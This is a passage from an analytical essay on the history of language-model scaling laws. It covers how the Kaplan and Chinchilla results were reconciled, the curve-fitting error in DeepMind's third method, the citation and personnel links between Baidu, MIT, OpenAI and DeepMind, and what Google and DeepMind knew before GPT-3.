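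Two papers published in June 2024 tested the schedule explanation, and in both the schedule made little difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to the parameter counts of Kaplan and colleagues, which left out the embeddings. The main layers of a transformer grow roughly as the cube of its width, but the embeddings grow only in proportion to the width, so they are a large part of a small model and a tiny part of a big one. In DeepMind's family of models, the embeddings have as many parameters as the rest of the model when the rest has around 10 million. Leaving them out makes a small model look smaller than it is and makes its training appear to use less compute. Long runs of small models then look like the best choice when compute is low. This effect shrinks as compute increases, so the best model size appears to rise steeply.

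Pearce and Song showed this with a simulation. They took DeepMind's formula, in which the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, and generated loss curves for 20 model sizes across OpenAI's range. They then analyzed the curves with OpenAI's way of counting, which leaves out embedding parameters. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the estimate used for the formula's constants, compared with OpenAI's published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. As long as each model had its best learning rate, different schedules changed the exponent by only 0.03.

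The same adjustment accounts for most of the disagreement about how loss depends on compute. OpenAI's exponent at fixed batch size was 0.057, while DeepMind's constants imply 0.155 once the floor E is subtracted. When Pearce and Song counted as OpenAI did and fitted a curve without a floor, DeepMind's formula gave 0.066. The laboratories were therefore measuring much the same curve, and they disagreed mainly about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

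Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did the experiments again at roughly OpenAI's scale, with more than 900 runs, 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. They copied OpenAI's set-up and then corrected it step by step. On one of the collections, the results were:

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest |
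|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value of 0.84 is close to the 0.88 that OpenAI measured before adjusting for its very large batches, which lowered the figure to 0.73. Leaving out the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. At small budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models had to train for longer than they should have.

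Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although DeepMind had given this as its main explanation for the difference from OpenAI's result. The final set-up reached 0.50 with no decay at all. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing OpenAI's result to its use of the early part of training runs that had not converged.

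In these experiments, counting accounts for a little over a third of the gap, far less than Pearce and Song suggest. Porian and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, since they used about a thousand times as much compute and measured each correction separately. They tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommends, which could have favored DeepMind's answer, but they checked and found that this probably mattered little. On the second collection, where they did no tuning, the final exponent was 0.52. They point out that all of these distortions shrink as models grow, so DeepMind was partly right to blame the small scale of OpenAI's experiments.

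### The error in DeepMind's third fit

The 12 trillion tokens that the formula method recommended for a model of GPT-3's size were a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found it at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They didn't have DeepMind's measurements, so they recovered them from a figure in the paper, in which each dot is a model. A dot's position gives the model's size and compute, and its color gives the loss to within about 0.01. They read off 245 runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula again:

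$$L(N, D) = 1.817 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.366}}$$

Under this version, the best model size grows as C^0.51, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, DeepMind's constants give a model of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or around 60 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or around 18 per parameter, which is almost exactly the Chinchilla model DeepMind had already built.

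A fitting program adjusts the constants until further changes hardly improve the match. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. Rounding added another error for anyone who used the published numbers. The paper gives β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which overstates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

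The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. Their range is about 50 times wider and, at 10²⁶ operations, is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The inconsistency was visible in DeepMind's tables from the start, but no one published the explanation for 25 months, nearly as long as OpenAI's allocation rule had lasted.

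### Refits by other laboratories and on DeepMind's data

Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's 2023 technical report on PaLM 2 as a replication of DeepMind's finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. DeepSeek repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget analysis on several text collections in the 2024 paper on its first large language model. It got an exponent near DeepMind's on its main collection but 0.578 on a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and attributed the difference to that text's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek trained on it more than once, since it is fairly small. In 2024, the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, applied the formula method to their own runs and found that the best number of tokens per parameter was higher than DeepMind had found. They attributed this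 to improvements in model design, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got DeepMind's result.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper. The standard formula for the size of a transformer gave counts that differed from the reported ones for all 50 models, by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the recovered data with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the best ratio but not its trend with scale, while subtracting a constant from each made the best ratio fall as compute grew. Omitting embeddings has a similar effect, and OpenAI's rule is wrong in the same direction.

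Most of these checks, and several newer ones, use the same data points, taken from one figure. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which refitted five published sets of runs, still had to use Epoch AI's transcription because DeepMind never released its raw measurements. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a small neural network fitted the 245 points better than DeepMind's formula did but implied a best split close to the formula's, with an exponent of 0.51 for size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the parabolas fitted in the fixed-budget method are systematically biased.

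Several newer formulas now compete with DeepMind's. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents Farseer, a formula that fits a large set of new runs better than DeepMind's does. On those runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) has about a third of the error of DeepMind's when both predict the losses of models larger than those used in the fit. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) presents a formula that includes batch size. It implies a quite different split of compute between parameters and training tokens from a direct fit of DeepMind's formula, although the researchers who proposed it say it isn't the most reliable tool for choosing that split. The constants also depend on which runs are included in the fit. In one experiment in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the constant A was about 4.3 million with one selection of runs and about 239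 with another. An optimum near 20 tokens per parameter is well supported at Chinchilla's scale, but much less so for runs a hundred times larger.

None of this work is an independent rediscovery, because all of the researchers, including those at DeepMind, knew the result they were checking. Hoffmann and colleagues did their own runs and fits, but they took their question from OpenAI's paper, along with the assumption that the best model size follows a power law in compute. Their paper is a correction, meaning that it finds and fixes an error in a known result.

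| Work | Training runs | Result on allocation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Own, over 400 models | Size and data grow about equally | Correction of OpenAI's rule |
| Google's PaLM 2 report, 2023 | Google's | About equal growth | Replication |
| DeepSeek's paper, 2024 | DeepSeek's | Roughly equal growth, varying with the text | Replication |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | DeepMind's, read off a figure | Exponent 0.51, about 20 tokens per parameter | Correction of DeepMind's formula fit |
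| Pearce and Song, 2024 | DeepMind's formula and five tiny models | Exponent 0.49 | Replication of both papers, with an explanation |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | Own, over 900 runs | Exponents 0.50 and 0.52 | Replication of both papers, with an explanation |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | DeepMind's, read off a figure | About 20 tokens per parameter | Replication |

### What the 26 months say about difficulty

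In the 26 months after OpenAI's paper, only DeepMind published a well-supported correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. DeepMind had itself trained Gopher at about one token per parameter. Three groups had published power laws by January 2020, and even allowing for the links between them, the correct allocation was published much less often. A rival lab waiting for it in 2021 had no reason to expect it soon.

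The right exponent could be measured with relatively little compute. The last set-up of Porian and colleagues, including the search for good settings, took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a tenth of one percent of GPT-3's training compute. Any laboratory planning a model like GPT-3 could have run it many times over. Part of the problem was visible in OpenAI's paper, where a figure shows that at many budgets the best number of steps was close to or below the 3,000 steps of warmup. But the researchers of 2024 knew which exponent they were looking for. A researcher who got 0.7 in 2021 would have seen that it agreed with OpenAI's and might well have stopped there.

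A developer who trained one large model and got a loss close to the forecast also had no sign that anything was wrong. The corrected DeepMind formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap that is easy to miss. Yet by the same formula, a model with well-balanced size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Some of the delay probably came from trust in OpenAI, which had published an answer and then built GPT-3, giving other developers a reason to skip the experiment. The 26 months therefore measure how long a published mistake lasted, and a laboratory without OpenAI's paper might have needed more time or less. It might have settled on a constant ratio like Komatsuzaki's and been roughly right in 2020. It might also have made OpenAI's mistakes independently, since leaving out the embeddings and using the same warmup for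 every model are both natural choices.

A paper also appears later than the discovery it reports. Hoffmann and colleagues needed their fits to choose Chinchilla's size, so DeepMind knew the result before it trained the model. Another laboratory could have found it earlier and kept it to itself.

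## Citations, shared authors and shared formulas as tests of independence

The papers from Baidu, MIT, OpenAI and DeepMind could report four separate discoveries or one that passed from group to group, depending on what each group had learned from the others before it ran its experiments. Four tests can help distinguish these cases. They check whether the later researchers could have read the earlier work, whether they cited it, whether anyone moved between the groups, and whether the results share a distinctive formula or mistake.

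Few groups pass the reading test. Each paper was free online from the day it appeared, so a group passes only if it finished its work before the earlier paper came out. Baidu's results also reached people who don't follow research papers. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, advertised a 2018 conference talk in which Joel Hestness described his laboratory's studies of growing data sets and computing power.

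A citation shows that a paper's authors knew of the earlier work, but not when they learned of it. Authors add references while they write, sometimes months after the last experiment, so the cited paper may have influenced the work or may only have turned up in a late search. A missing citation proves even less. Checking for shared authors can detect the transfer of unpublished knowledge, because employees who change jobs take what they have seen with them.

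Two groups that measure the same thing properly should agree, so agreement on a correct result is poor evidence of copying. A shared error or unusual formula is better evidence, though some errors, such as leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count, are easy to make independently.

### MIT's debt to Baidu

Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT openly started from Baidu's study. They call the cost of its search prohibitive, say it offers no way to predict the error of a particular network, and present their own work as a remedy for both problems. The two papers have no authors in common.

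Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT devised the joint formula for size and data themselves. They reasoned that when a developer fixes one quantity and increases the other, the error levels off, and that this level must fall as the fixed quantity grows. They chose the simplest expression that behaves this way for both quantities, a sum of two power laws and a constant. They say the Baidu paper had noted the leveling off but had not related that level to anything else. They therefore took the question and the power law in data from the Baidu paper, and worked out the rest from their own measurements.

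### The people who left Baidu

The strongest link between Baidu and OpenAI is Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who left Baidu about two years before Baidu's paper came out. He is the last author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, which credits him with guidance throughout the project. According to Big Technology's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), which draws on more than two dozen interviews, he joined Baidu's AI group in November 2014, later spent ten months at Google, and moved to OpenAI in 2016.

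In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about his work at Baidu, where he had plenty of data and GPUs to build the best speech recognition system he could. He saw "very consistent patterns" as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and put in new data while repeating it fewer times. At first he assumed the patterns were specific to speech. Shortly before OpenAI's founding he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn", which he took to mean that the pattern was general. He says he then saw the same thing in robotics and in the video game Dota, and that he formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017.

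This recollection dates from years later and may be shaped by hindsight, but Baidu's 2016 paper on the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2, of which Amodei was first author, supports part of it. Hestness and colleagues cite that paper as earlier evidence for their own finding, because the recognizer's errors fell as a power law in the amount of training data while the network stayed at 68 million parameters. The paper doesn't show when Amodei came to think that the pattern held everywhere.

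OpenAI's paper can't count as an independent discovery. Amodei, one of its authors, had helped find the regularity at Baidu, and his early work is part of the background to both papers. But his involvement also makes Baidu's decision to publish matter less for OpenAI, because he already had the idea in December 2017. OpenAI would probably have looked for scaling laws even if Baidu had not published.

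Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI knew of Baidu's paper by the time they wrote their own, since they cite it along with a 2019 follow-up by three of the same authors. They don't seem to have taken any numbers from it, because their result on how fast data should grow with model size is the opposite of Baidu's.

Several people who wrote the Baidu paper later joined rival companies. Big Technology reports that fights over control, and then meddling by powerful people in China, led many researchers to leave the laboratory. Heewoo Jun moved to OpenAI and co-wrote a second OpenAI paper on scaling, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020). He is not an author of the January paper, so his move is not evidence that he helped with it. By October 2019, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou were at Google, where they co-wrote the paper on T5, a language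 model.

A lab can hire a researcher without acting on that researcher's earlier results. Mostofa Patwary, from the Baidu paper, and Rewon Child, from OpenAI's, both worked on Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Baidu's results implied that training text should grow faster than the model. Yet Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. That is the lowest ratio among the six large models that Hoffmann and colleagues compare.

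### MIT and OpenAI at nearly the same time

The MIT and OpenAI papers come closest to a parallel discovery, because they appeared only four months apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who published first, could not have read the OpenAI paper. The evidence that Kaplan and colleagues worked independently of the MIT paper is their footnote about timing. If they had literally finished before the MIT paper appeared, OpenAI had its results by late September 2019 and held them for about four months.

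Nobody outside OpenAI can check the footnote, and any laboratory has a reason to write one. The details fit it, though. The reference list contains the MIT paper twice under two different labels, one for the footnote and one for the main text, which looks like the result of hurried late additions. The formulas also differ. Kaplan and colleagues call MIT's form similar to theirs, but their own formula for size and data together is

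$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents of OpenAI's laws for parameters and for data. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and OpenAI's law for parameters remains, and with an unlimited model the first term vanishes and the law for data remains. There is no floor, and the two terms add up before the formula raises them to a small power, α_D, of about 0.095.

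The two formulas give very different results when their two terms are equal. In OpenAI's formula, the loss is then about 7 percent higher than it would be if only one of the two quantities were limited. In MIT's formula, the error above the floor is twice as high. A group that had copied MIT's idea would hardly have ended up with OpenAI's formula.

In the later OpenAI paper, Henighan and colleagues do include a floor, fitting a power law plus a constant to images, video and mathematics problems. They cite both Baidu and MIT in their introduction, but the constant need not reflect MIT's influence. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that, once the loss levels off, the distance from the floor might be a better measure of performance.

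### DeepMind's formula and its missing citations

Hoffmann and colleagues cite neither Baidu's work nor MIT's. They credit Kaplan and colleagues as the first to show a predictable relationship between model size and loss "over many orders of magnitude". That wording is fair, because the MIT group's networks for any one data set differed in size by a factor of at most 16,000, and OpenAI's by about two million. But a reader who knew only the DeepMind paper would think research on scaling laws began with Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020.

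The omission is striking because DeepMind's formula for loss has the same three terms as MIT's. Hoffmann and colleagues derive theirs from a classical way of splitting up a learning system's error. The parts are the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, and the further loss of the transformer actually trained with a single pass over D tokens.

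These three pieces always add up to the total loss, because each is the difference in loss between one predictor and the next. The formula is a substantive claim only because it also assumes that the second piece depends on N alone, that the third depends on D alone, and that both shrink as power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory that predicts an exponent of one half for both, though the result for model size applies to two-layer networks. Both of their fitted exponents were well below one half.

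Researchers can write a derivation in an appendix after they already have the formula, so it doesn't prove that DeepMind's researchers had never seen MIT's. The OpenAI paper, which they had studied closely, would have led them to it. But splitting the error this way is textbook material, and the Baidu paper reports that earlier theory already predicted a power law plus a constant for a network of fixed size. Small details also suggest separate work. DeepMind uses α for model size and β for data, while MIT uses them the other way round, and DeepMind has no equivalent of the outer function that MIT added for networks close to random guessing. Most likely, both groups reached the same formula separately because it is the simplest one that fits.

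The missing citations don't prove ignorance either. Erich Elsen, an author of the DeepMind paper, also co-wrote Deep Speech 2, so at least one member of the team had worked with the Baidu group.

DeepMind much more clearly built on OpenAI's work, and the best evidence is a shared mistake. In February 2022, weeks before the Chinchilla paper, a DeepMind group published scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several people, including Jordan Hoffmann, worked on both papers. The February paper used the same number of training tokens for every model, as OpenAI had done, and Hoffmann and colleagues write that this may have led it to underestimate the benefit of mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's second paper had also repeated the original advice, with exponents for the best model size between 0.64 and 0.75 for every kind of data. This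 was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because seven of the first paper's ten authors had worked on the second.

| Earlier and later group | Months between papers | Does the later paper cite the earlier? | People in common | Shared formula or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu and MIT | 21 | Yes, as the most relevant prior work | No shared author | Power law in data |
| Baidu and OpenAI | 25 | Yes, as among the closest | Amodei | Power law in data, but opposite results on how fast data should grow |
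| MIT and OpenAI | 4 | Yes, apparently late | No shared author | Similar aim, different formula |
| Baidu and DeepMind | 51 | No | Elsen | Only the general shape of the curve |
| MIT and DeepMind | 30 | No | No shared author | Same three-term formula |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 26 | Yes, as the starting point | No shared author | Estimate of compute; fixed token count in DeepMind's February paper |

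The links form a single chain. The 2014 and 2015 speech work led to Baidu's 2017 paper, which led to MIT's. Amodei took his experience from that speech work to OpenAI, and OpenAI's paper led to DeepMind's. The chain also goes back further than Baidu, since Hestness and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one Banko and Brill used in 2001.

### Strict, middle and loose counts

The number of rediscoveries depends on how much contact a group may have had with earlier discoverers and still count as a rediscoverer. A strict definition allows no connection through citations, shared colleagues or borrowed methods. A middle definition lets a group borrow the question as long as it gathers its own data and works out its own answer. A loose definition requires only that the group gather its own data. The table excludes the first group to publish each result and counts later groups up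 to March 2022.

| Result | First to publish | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls along a predictable curve | Baidu, 2017 | 0 | 2 (MIT, OpenAI) | 4 (Komatsuzaki, MIT, OpenAI, DeepMind) |
| Model size and data should grow equally | Komatsuzaki, 2019 | 0 | 1 (DeepMind) | 1 (DeepMind) |

The middle count for the predictable curve is the least stable, because a critic could exclude the MIT group, the OpenAI group, or both. The MIT group took both its question and the power law in data from Baidu, and Amodei already had a rough version of the answer when he joined OpenAI. Both groups stay in the table because each measured something Baidu had not. The MIT group measured the joint effect of model size and data, and the OpenAI group measured the effect of compute.

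The loose count is a ceiling, because it lets in replications such as Komatsuzaki's.

The second row contains a rediscovery only if Komatsuzaki's rule of thumb deserves to be called the first discovery. Otherwise, DeepMind was first. Hoffmann and colleagues don't cite Komatsuzaki, but the OpenAI paper does, and it notes the parallels between his findings on compute and its own.

The papers can't be used to make a similar count of how often people independently discovered that very large models are useful, because GPT-3 was the first public demonstration and the developers of later large models could all have seen it.

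### Whether any single paper was necessary

These links don't refute the view that the papers were redundant. Researchers who read the same literature and own the same machines are likely to run the same experiments, so contact between them is part of what makes rediscovery probable. A strict count finds no independent rediscoveries, so nobody worked in isolation, but the next group might still have found the same result if the previous paper had never appeared.

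A better test is to ask what the later group would still have had without a particular earlier paper. Without Baidu's study, the MIT group would still have had three others, from 2015, 2017 and 2018, that Rosenfeld and colleagues cite for power laws between error and the amount of data. They would also have had the practice of enlarging a network by a fixed rule, which they took from research on image classifiers. They would have lost the breadth of Baidu's evidence, which they describe as "strikingly consistent". OpenAI would have lost even less, because it had Amodei, and Kaplan and colleagues could also cite two studies of language from 2001.

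DeepMind would have lost the most if OpenAI had not published its paper. DeepMind's researchers took from it the estimate of compute, the assumption that the best model size follows a power law, and a rival answer to compare with their own. They would probably have faced the question anyway, since a developer with a fixed budget has to choose a model size. But their paper shows no sign of another line of scaling research that they could have used instead.

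The argument from shared literature has a weakness, because power-law learning curves had been in print since the early 1990s, yet for most of that time nobody tested them on large networks in several fields. The spread of GPUs and large data sets explains much of the delay. In his interview with Patel, Amodei suggests that his assignment also happened to suit the discovery. A team that must make a product as accurate as possible will try more data and more layers, whereas a postdoc needs an idea that looks clever and new. If he is right, rediscovery became more likely each time a company set up a well-equipped product team.

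Patel objected that many people had watched neural networks improve at speech or games, but very few had concluded that the same would happen everywhere. Amodei replied that he didn't know why he had, and that his obsession with the idea "may just have been random". If it was, the number of laboratories with the right papers and machines is a poor guide to how many would have found scaling laws, because most had no one looking for them.

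## What Google and DeepMind knew before they published

Citations and shared formulas show how published results are connected, but a laboratory may also have unpublished findings. Google is the obvious place to look for them because its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, it designs its own chips (TPUs) for training networks, and in 2020 it owned both Google Brain and DeepMind.

To get ahead of OpenAI, Google needed machines, text, engineers and a network design that keeps improving as it grows. It also needed a fitted formula to forecast the result of a large run, and someone in charge of the machines who believed the forecast enough to spend money on it. For years Google had some of these without the others.

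### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A document from the time is the best evidence, because its author didn't know how things would turn out. Published papers count as such documents, although they contain only what the company chose to release. Recollections by named insiders rank next. They can cover matters that were never published, and colleagues can contradict them, but memory is unreliable. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that an early Google network, about 50 times larger than any before it, beat the previous best result on a test with 20,000 categories of images. He gave the improvement as 60 percent when he spoke to Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), and as 70 percent a year later on the podcast Latent Space (2026). That discrepancy is harmless, but anyone relying on Dean's recollections also needs him to remember correctly what Google Brain understood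 in 2019 and what it understood only by 2021. A recollection deserves more weight when it embarrasses the speaker's own side than when it flatters it.

Anonymous and second-hand reports are the weakest evidence because outsiders usually can't check them, though they can be right. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's next project would train on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. That looks like an early report of DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI announced 11 months later. At least two developers at leading laboratories have said informally that news of unpublished work sometimes passes between peers, but no record of those conversations exists. If they are right, some discoveries that look independent began with news from peers.

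### What Google had in print by mid-2020

Google had enough text to train a large language model 13 years before GPT-3. Dean told Patel that in 2007 he helped the company's translation team build a table of how often every five-word sequence occurs in two trillion words, more text than Chinchilla was trained on. The table held only counts and used no neural network. Noam Shazeer, a long-time Google engineer and co-inventor of the transformer, says he never felt that count-based models would become artificial intelligence. The first neural language models changed his view, and he came to regard predicting the next word as the best problem in the world because it is simple to state and the training data is nearly unlimited.

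Google Brain then spent years making networks bigger. Four projects it published from 2017 to 2020 show how close it came to finding a scaling law.

In 2017, Sun and colleagues used 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection and found that image recognition accuracy grew logarithmically with the amount of data. This disagreed with Baidu's power law. Their result is the closest thing to a scaling law that Google published before 2020, but it covers only images and has no term for compute.

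The October 2019 paper on the language model T5 came closer to OpenAI's question. The T5 team asked how a developer should use four times as much compute, and tried training for longer, using larger batches, building a bigger model, and combining several models. Every option helped, and a model twice as big that trained for twice as long did about as well as one four times as big. This experiment tested how to allocate compute, but only for a single increase, and the team compared scores on language tests, which change less smoothly than loss. They did not fit a curve to the results, which is a little surprising because Sharan Narang, who had worked on the Baidu paper, was on the team and knew how to do it. Presumably the team wanted a good model and did not need a forecast.

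In January 2020, the same month as OpenAI's scaling paper, Google presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developers had people rate conversations from several versions, and the versions with lower loss got better ratings. This was some evidence, at least for chatting, that lower loss goes with greater usefulness, a question Kaplan and colleagues had just left open. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meena took 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 needed, so Google was already using compute on that order, though on a much smaller model.

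In June 2020, a month after GPT-3, Google published GShard, a mixture-of-experts translation model with 600 billion parameters. That was too soon to be a response, so Google's engineers must have been able to train models across thousands of chips before they read about GPT-3. But GShard is less like GPT-3 than its parameter count suggests, because it uses few of its parameters at a time and so takes far less compute per token.

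### Shazeer's slides from 2018

The most revealing Google document is a set of slides that Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, showed again at a chip design conference under the title "Flashback to 2018". He supplied the date himself, seven years later, but it fits the slides, which cite OpenAI's first GPT paper, from June 2018, and use the rental price of Google's second-generation TPU.

Shazeer began with two transformers that Google had trained on Wikipedia, leaving out the article on Abraham Lincoln. He gave each model the article's title and let it write. The one with 33 million parameters called Lincoln an "American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The one with 5 billion parameters, about 150 times larger, wrote a sober biography of a lawyer and politician, but got his birthplace and the number of his presidency wrong. Shazeer described the samples as mildly cherry-picked.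 They demonstrate the effect of scale without measuring it, and GPT-3 gave the public roughly the same demonstration two years later.

Then, under the heading "Something is wrong with you", he went through people's reasons for keeping language models small. If the training set is too small, trillions of words are available on the web. If the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, Mesh-TensorFlow, Google's software for splitting a network across many processors, can divide it up. If the computer is too slow, build a supercomputer. He worked out the cost for two sizes of model:

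$$10^{9} \text{ parameters} \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens} \times 6 = 6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

$$10^{11} \text{ parameters} \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens} \times 6 = 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

One TPU, at $1.35 an hour, could do the smaller job in a day. The larger job took about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. It needed a machine about a thousand times as fast running for a week, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at the same price per TPU-hour. The multiplier of 6 in these compute estimates comes from OpenAI's C ≈ 6ND.

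Shazeer said that training compute is quadratic in the number of parameters, because a bigger model needs more operations per token and also more tokens "to fill brain". In effect he assumed one token per parameter. Training compute is then C = 6N² for N parameters, so the model should grow as the square root of compute, which is the growth rate that DeepMind measured in 2022. His ratio of tokens to parameters was about 20 times too low. At Chinchilla's ratio, 6 × 10²² operations would train a model of about 22 billion parameters on 450 billion tokens. Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of about 2.05 for that model and 2.09 for Shazeer's. After the old slides he showed a new one that read "I Told You So". His calculation doesn't count as an earlier discovery of the allocation rule, because it rested on a convenient assumption that he hadn't tested by experiment.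 It does show that a Google researcher had planned a model of nearly GPT-3's size in 2018 from a rough calculation, without any scaling law.

### No sign of a fitted formula

No public source shows a fitted scaling law for language models inside Google before January 2020, and Dean has come close to saying there wasn't one. He told Latent Space that his team never wrote "a sophisticated scaling analysis" but for six or seven years had the mantra "bigger model, more data, better results". If that period began with the large networks of about 2012, it ended in 2018 or 2019. His account deserves more weight than most recollections because he has no obvious reason to understate what his laboratory knew and was conceding a point to OpenAI.

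This evidence can't rule out that some researcher at Google had an unpublished scaling plot. Google Brain was large, and Dean would not have seen everything. Anybody there could also read Baidu's formula, or ask Narang about it. Google seems to have lacked its own curve for compute, the kind that lets a manager predict how well a run 100 times larger will perform. Its researchers could have drawn one with the T5 team's software and a few weeks of TPU time. On this evidence, the OpenAI paper saved Google at most some months of work on the formula, and Google learned nothing surprising from it about the direction.

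### Who could spend Google's compute

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later ran Google's work on large language models for about a year. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he says he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the chips and the people who had invented the technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan assumed that OpenAI was "probably just doing duplicative research" and that Google would finish first.

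This is good evidence about what a well-informed person expected in 2019 and early 2020. Somebody inside the leading laboratory thought an independent GPT-3 would probably appear soon, but it didn't.

Luan attributes this to how Google Brain allocated its chips. Each researcher got a credit to spend on chips, whose price moved with supply and demand. He told Latent Space that a researcher who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thinks Google would have easily beaten OpenAI if a manager had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

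Shazeer confirmed to Patel that everyone had one credit and people could pool them, but he liked the system. He thought researchers who had to persuade a boss to give them chips had a reason to claim that a failing project was going well, and that people dropped bad ideas more readily under the credit system. In his view, the more centralized arrangement for Gemini, Google's later family of models, brought better collaboration but also some of that exaggeration.

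Asked about Luan's account, Dean said he would "somewhat agree", and described to Latent Space a one-page memo in which he told colleagues they were being stupid to fragment their resources. The memo came after GPT-3, since the efforts he lists as competing for compute include DeepMind's Chinchilla and its image-and-text model Flamingo, both from 2022, and it led to Gemini. It shows that Google was still dividing its machines and its best people two years after GPT-3, but only suggests what happened before then.

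Luan's account of the period before GPT-3 is also partly second-hand, because he was at OpenAI then. He tells the story as a founder whose later company, Adept, was built on the idea that focus wins. Meena also counts against his account. The laboratory that trained it found 10²³ operations for a chatbot, so it could evidently make large bets, and GPT-3 needed only three times as much. The credits probably made a run like GPT-3 hard to organize but not impossible, since someone senior who wanted one badly enough could have overridden them.

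The press has reported an internal memo in which Shazeer urged Google to build much larger language models, but the memo has not become public, so this evidence is second-hand. It adds little to the slides, which make the same case with numbers. Together, the slides and Luan's testimony establish that at least one of Google's most respected researchers believed in scale before GPT-3 and did not persuade the company.

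Dean's explanation has more to do with usefulness. During the pandemic many Google employees chatted with Meena over lunch, so the company had a popular chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT. He told Patel that Google judged it as a search company would. The model made things up and might say something offensive, while a search engine ought to be right nearly all the time. He and his colleagues "didn't quite appreciate" how much people would want help with things they would never type into a search box, such as writing a note to the vet or summarizing a document. As chief scientist, Dean has an incentive to attribute Google's lateness to caution, but he also admits a misjudgment here.

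Patel asked Shazeer whether Google should have kept the transformer secret. Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which is often visible in what other companies are doing. If the same is true of scaling, the GPT-3 paper and the products that followed helped Google more than any formula could have, because Google already had the ingredients and had nearly worked out the formula itself.

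### DeepMind and the year that Gopher stayed secret

DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model 60 percent larger than GPT-3, for 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data center in Georgia. It published the paper about Gopher in December 2021, so for a year the public knew nothing about the model. The training dates come from DeepMind's own paper, but they are specific enough that many employees could have contradicted them, which makes them nearly as reliable as a log from the time.

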